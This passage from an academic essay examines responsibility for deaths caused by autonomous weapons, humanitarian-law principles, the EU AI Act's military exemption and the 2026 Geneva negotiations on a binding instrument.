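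Ramos-Zaga's alternative is "meaningful certification". Before anyone uses a weapon, engineers, lawyers and politicians would decide which behaviour is tolerable. During use, the weapon would have built-in limits such as exclusion zones, and afterwards investigators would reconstruct who decided what. In the valley, an exclusion zone around the farms would have saved the driver. But Ramos-Zaga says these limits are legitimate only if operators always keep a real power to override the machine. If human control fails structurally, operators cannot have that power, and his condition is impossible to meet.

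Moliner also reports that the American engineer Mary Cummings proposes replacing human control with certification. In her view, the most meaningful control over offensive autonomous weapons is deciding in advance which targets they may attack and under what conditions. So two authors who disagree about how responsibility changes with autonomy both give more weight to what people do before launch.

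The conditions for an omission suggest a fairly practical test for the operator. She is answerable for not stopping the attack if she could have stopped it, had enough time to think, and had information that would have led a competent person to stop it. She must also be allowed to make mistakes, because if her superiors punish every unnecessary cancellation, she will learn to let the countdown run. If an army cannot provide these conditions, it should not present her as the human in control, and the responsibility lies mainly with those who designed the arrangement and chose to use it.

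In his "dronética", or drone ethics, Terrones Rodríguez adopts the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's idea that military robots operate in a "swarm" of relations among people, institutions and machines, with no central controller. On this view, responsibility is distributed across the swarm, including its non-human parts. Terrones wants the people affected by drones to help design them. The humanitarian uses he has in mind include mapping floods, clearing mines and delivering medicines.

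This keeps the operator from being the only one blamed, but it may also let everyone else escape blame. A family that asks who killed the driver will learn little from being told that a swarm did. The humanitarian code of conduct that Terrones quotes is more definite, since it requires drone teams to take responsibility for harm to people and property and to resolve it. Participation also works much better for flood mapping than for weapons, because no army will invite people in enemy territory to help design the munitions it will fly over them.

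Terrones also wrote in 2021 that no army was yet using autonomous military robots, and gave this as a reason to focus more on the wider context and less on the individual machine. However, the Harpy was already in service. Terrones is affiliated with the CSIC's Institute of Philosophy, where Ausín works, but that is not evidence that Ausín shares his view.

### Whether anyone should delegate the decision

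Some critics would object to autonomous killing even if a named officer answered for every death. In the Spanish-language debate, Jorge Couceiro claims that it devalues its victims. Presumably he means that a person's death should at least matter to whoever causes it, and it cannot matter to software. Ramos-Zaga makes a similar point using the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. For Levinas, another person's face makes a moral demand on us, but the software processed the driver of the lorry as a heat signature or a probability.

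Sparrow later moved towards this kind of objection. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he conceded that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics had allowed, but argued that the weapons may fail to show respect for the enemy. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons illusory. It is hard to see much respect in a mine or in a shell fired at a map reference. Couceiro could answer that mines are wrong too, and many states have banned them, but artillery is a harder case for him. If a gunner does not devalue victims by firing without knowing who they are, Couceiro has to explain why using software that lacks the same knowledge would devalue them.

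The Hungarian philosopher Áron Dombrovszki defends autonomous weapons more broadly in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). He argues that nearly every objection to them applies equally to self-driving cars, which philosophers try to improve rather than forbid. A self-driving car can also kill someone through a decision that no programmer foresaw, so if a responsibility gap were reason enough to condemn autonomous weapons, it would be reason enough to condemn the cars too.

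This works against anyone who relies on the responsibility gap alone. But Sparrow's first premise concerns the conduct of war, so he can consistently treat weapons and cars differently. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a car that kills a pedestrian has failed at its task, while a weapon that kills has usually succeeded. Pedestrians may also benefit from safer traffic, but people in the area of a strike rarely gain anything from it. Dombrovszki discusses an argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, intended to apply to weapons but not to cars, that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. It is doubtful that this matters to the victim, since soldiers also kill for bad reasons, and a pilot's vengeful motive does not make a lawful strike unlawful.

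The strongest case for delegation is still Arkin's argument that machines might commit fewer violations than soldiers do. Nobody has shown this for the confused settings in which civilians most often die, and laboratory accuracy would not show it. But if it were true somewhere, the work on omissions would count against the critics. An army that had a more accurate autonomous weapon and could use it, but chose a less accurate crewed one, would meet all four conditions for an omission. It could not excuse the additional deaths merely by saying that it had failed to act. Ausín has not drawn this conclusion, and he could resist it by arguing that there are better reasons not to use the autonomous weapon.

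## Humanitarian law and the choice between regulation and a ban

An agreement among philosophers on who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills would not bind any army. Ausín and Margarita Robles Carrillo, an international lawyer at the University of Granada, address this weakness of ethics in their essay *Ética y Derecho en la Revolución Digital* (2021). They treat ethics as voluntary and law as compulsory. Someone who ignores an ethical principle risks disapproval or public shame, while someone who breaks a law faces sanctions. If an act offends a person's dignity, only legal procedures can guarantee that it stops and that the victim receives redress.

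### What Ausín asks of ethics and of law

In their account, law turns voluntary values into obligations. Ethics informs legislators when they draft a rule, helps them rethink it when technology changes, and gives it legitimacy among the people who have to obey it. They think a law on biometric recognition, for example, is bound to fail if it ignores the public's widespread rejection of the technology.

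They too object to companies that use ethics as an excuse to avoid regulation, and they add that replacing regulation with ethics corrupts ethics, which is meant to be critical.

Violators of international humanitarian law often go unpunished, so Ausín and Robles's claim that sanctions invariably follow when someone breaks a legal rule is plainly untrue there, and it is optimistic about any legal system. Binding rules still have advantages over voluntary ones. A defence ministry can rewrite its own code overnight, whereas a state usually has to give public notice before it leaves a treaty.

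The essay describes four ways international law deals with a new technology. Some norms, such as respect for basic human rights, apply to every activity. Other existing rules extend to the technology directly or by analogy, as the rules for ordinary contracts do to online ones. Some rules, such as those on civil liability, need to be revised but not replaced. States have to write new law on some other matters, such as whether an AI system should have legal personality.

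The essay does not mention weapons or war, though it opens a journal issue that includes an article by Moliner on AI in defence. But the four ways fit the dispute about autonomous weapons fairly well. The ban on attacking civilians applies to any weapon. Rules on landmines, which also kill without anyone choosing the victim, might apply by analogy. States could revise how they examine new weapons, or they could write a treaty. The essay does not explain how to choose among these options, beyond insisting that law must continue to order life in society.

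Ausín's other legal text from 2021 makes more specific demands. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI, and a group of academics and professionals replied to the public consultation. *An Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Europe* (Fernandez-Aller, Fernandez de Velasco and colleagues, 2021), which lists Ausín last of seven authors, summarises their reply. It criticises the Commission for relying on self-regulation and individual commitment, and calls for a European legal framework based on human rights, including social and economic rights as well as privacy and political freedoms.

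Like Ausín in his own 2021 article, they ask for testing and independent certification. They also want developers to monitor a system's effects after deployment. They compare AI to a new bridge. Inspectors can check the quality of cars one at a time, but a bridge changes how a whole community moves, so planning it requires a collective debate.

The authors favour what the Spanish philosopher Miguel Ángel Quintanilla calls "endearing technologies". One feature of these is docility, which means that a human operator controls how the technology works, and this comes close to the idea of human control of weapons. The radar-hunting Harpy is not docile once it is in the air, because no operator controls it. But a remotely piloted drone is docile, so docility can hardly be enough to make a weapon acceptable.

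The article's list of neglected risks includes political manipulation and mass surveillance, but not military AI. The Commission had excluded military uses from its white paper, which would explain the gap, but the authors criticised the white paper for many other omissions and could have added this one.

### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which followed the white paper and has been in force since August 2024, also leaves out the military. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries.

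The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under Recital 24, the Act covers software developed for an army if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily. A program that recognises vehicles is therefore exempt when an air force uses it to find targets, but not when a police force borrows it to watch traffic.

It looks odd that the Act provides for human oversight of programs that rank job applicants but not of software that selects a lorry to destroy. The recital's reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The strength of the second reason depends on how well international law regulates that use.

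### Three rules and the judgements they require

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, is the main treaty on how armies may attack. Spain has joined it, but the United States, Israel and India have not. Its core rules on attacks still bind those three states as customary law.

*Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A man with a rifle walking beside a flock of goats near the front may be a fighter, or a herder guarding his animals against thieves. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so software would have to judge what the man is doing with the rifle, not just recognise it. In case of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to treat him as a civilian. But a classifier produces a score, such as 0.9, and the protocol does not specify how high that score must be before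 attackers may target him.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a block of flats where twelve people are asleep. Armed forces already use software that can estimate how many of them an explosion would kill. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying the launcher matters a great deal if it is about to fire on a city, and very little if a ceasefire starts in an hour. Even a commander who knew all this would have no formula for how many civilian deaths destroying the launcher would justify.

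*Precaution* requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Suppose a munition has correctly identified a tank on a bridge when a school bus drives up behind it. The bus may pass if the munition waits two minutes, but the tank may escape if it waits ten. The software has to recognise the bus, predict how both vehicles will move, and determine how long to wait.

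A weapon can be good at distinguishing military targets and still perform badly on the other requirements of humanitarian law. The Harpy, for example, might identify a military radar perfectly but still dive onto it when an ambulance is parked alongside.

Ausín and Robles, discussing digital technology in general, object to treating perfection and efficiency as authorities that displace deliberation about values and rights, in which people exercise their judgement. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they separate technical rules, which select efficient means, from choices that depend on values. Applied to proportionality, this distinction makes estimating the size of an explosion a technical matter, while deciding whether twelve deaths would be excessive depends on values. This suggests that a person should make the second decision, but it doesn't settle when, since a commander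 could decide before launch and give the munition a limit.

### Is existing law enough?

Lawyers who think so point out that these rules are addressed to people, so a machine need not understand proportionality if the commander who launches it has good reason to expect a lawful result. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that a ban was therefore unnecessary. Using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful where both are present, but the same weapon may be lawful in an empty desert or on the open sea. Article 36 of the protocol, from which the British campaigning organisation takes its name, also requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law.

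Lawyers who want a treaty can accept most of this, but they worry about what the rules leave open, such as how long a commander's judgement remains valid. If a munition circles for six hours, an assessment of the area made at dawn may be out of date by noon. The protocol does not say whether the whole flight is one attack or each dive is a new one. Weapon reviews also have gaps, because each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and engineers may change the software afterwards.

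Human Rights Watch, which has called for a ban since 2012, also appeals to the Martens clause. This 1899 provision protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The appeal is a weak legal argument because lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon, and public conscience is hard to measure. Ausín and Robles also care about what the public rejects, but they make the more modest claim that a law needs public acceptance to work.

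The argument about duration is much stronger. A commander who wants to obey the law cannot tell from the protocol how many hours are too many. A treaty could set limits, but states could also agree on how to interpret the existing rules.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states that want new rules now favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, instead of a ban on all of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has recommended a version of this since 2021. Its version would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the kinds of target and the duration and area of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require supervision by a person who can intervene in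 time. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) set out what it considers the critical elements of a binding instrument.

The ICRC's proposal would ban a sentry turret that shot at people by itself but allow an anti-missile battery. It would probably also allow the Harpy, with tighter limits on where and how long it could fly. An army could still use a munition that seeks out lorries, but not over a farming valley. The distinction between people and objects protects fewer people than it seems to, because an attack on a lorry usually endangers its driver.

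Spain supports a narrower version. In 2022 it submitted a working paper to the UN expert group on these weapons with Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The seven states would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. For other weapons with autonomous functions, they would require compliance with humanitarian law, appropriate human control throughout the weapon's life, and human accountability.

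States that support that prohibition give up little, because hardly any general wants a weapon that is outside the chain of command. Officers launch the Harpy on orders, so the ban would arguably not cover it. Most of the protection would have to come from the rules on human control, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to each state's discretion. In December 2024, Spain also voted with 165 other states for a General Assembly resolution setting up further talks in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

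Governments that resist a treaty have different reasons. The United States has argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. Russia considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to decide how to exercise control. India has called a binding treaty premature. China says it favours a ban, but it has defined the banned weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would buy.

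The American argument is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it is weak against the two-tier approach, which would leave many of the more accurate weapons legal. Opponents have a better argument, which is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and a software update could quickly remove that step. A state that complied might therefore face an enemy using prohibited weapons.

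### The negotiations of 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They made another appeal on 25 August 2026. In September, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reached a preliminary agreement on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of talks. Critics complained that the text weakened human control. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the group's report heavily watered down and blames those two states. (Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter on disarmament and clearly wants a treaty.)

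The group's report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Travers (2026) had asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether the conference would be another missed opportunity. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. At the midpoint, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though the figure may include some that were only open to one. The ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

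A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank as delegates tried to win over Russia and the United States:

| Time | Proposed task | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
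| Thursday evening | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate" | More of what the expert group was already doing |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear even to delegates |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions | New rules, but perhaps not binding ones |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No settled content or legal status |

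Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and also to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold blames the United States equally in his headline, but the specific objections in his account of the last night come from Russia. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, confirms that the conference of the convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. States can still turn the "instrument" into a protocol, but only if none of them objects.

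On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this with the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Spain joined both, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could therefore be clear and fairly strict, but the states that kept to it would have the same fear.

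### Which option Ausín's legal essays favour

Ausín's essays count most clearly against replacing law with a voluntary code of conduct. Both reject this for civilian technology, for reasons that do not depend on the technology being civilian. The objection has some importance because several governments prefer voluntary principles to a treaty.

The essays do not settle whether existing law is enough or a new treaty is needed. Humanitarian law is already binding, so someone who thinks it sufficient can agree with everything Ausín and Robles say about the difference between ethics and law. Defenders of existing law can also cite their denial that the digital revolution has created a legal vacuum, while critics can cite their claim that law cannot simply apply old rules to new circumstances. Ausín and Robles think law should develop more slowly and reflectively than technology does, so their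 essay offers limited support to campaigners who want a treaty within a year.

The essays also do not choose between a ban and regulation. Fernandez-Aller and colleagues ask for testing, certification and monitoring, which are ways to regulate a product that stays in use. Applied to weapons, these demands would fit the regulated tier of the ICRC's proposal, and docility would fit its requirement of human supervision. Supporting the banned tier would require a further premise about which uses no safeguard can make acceptable, and neither essay provides one for weapons.
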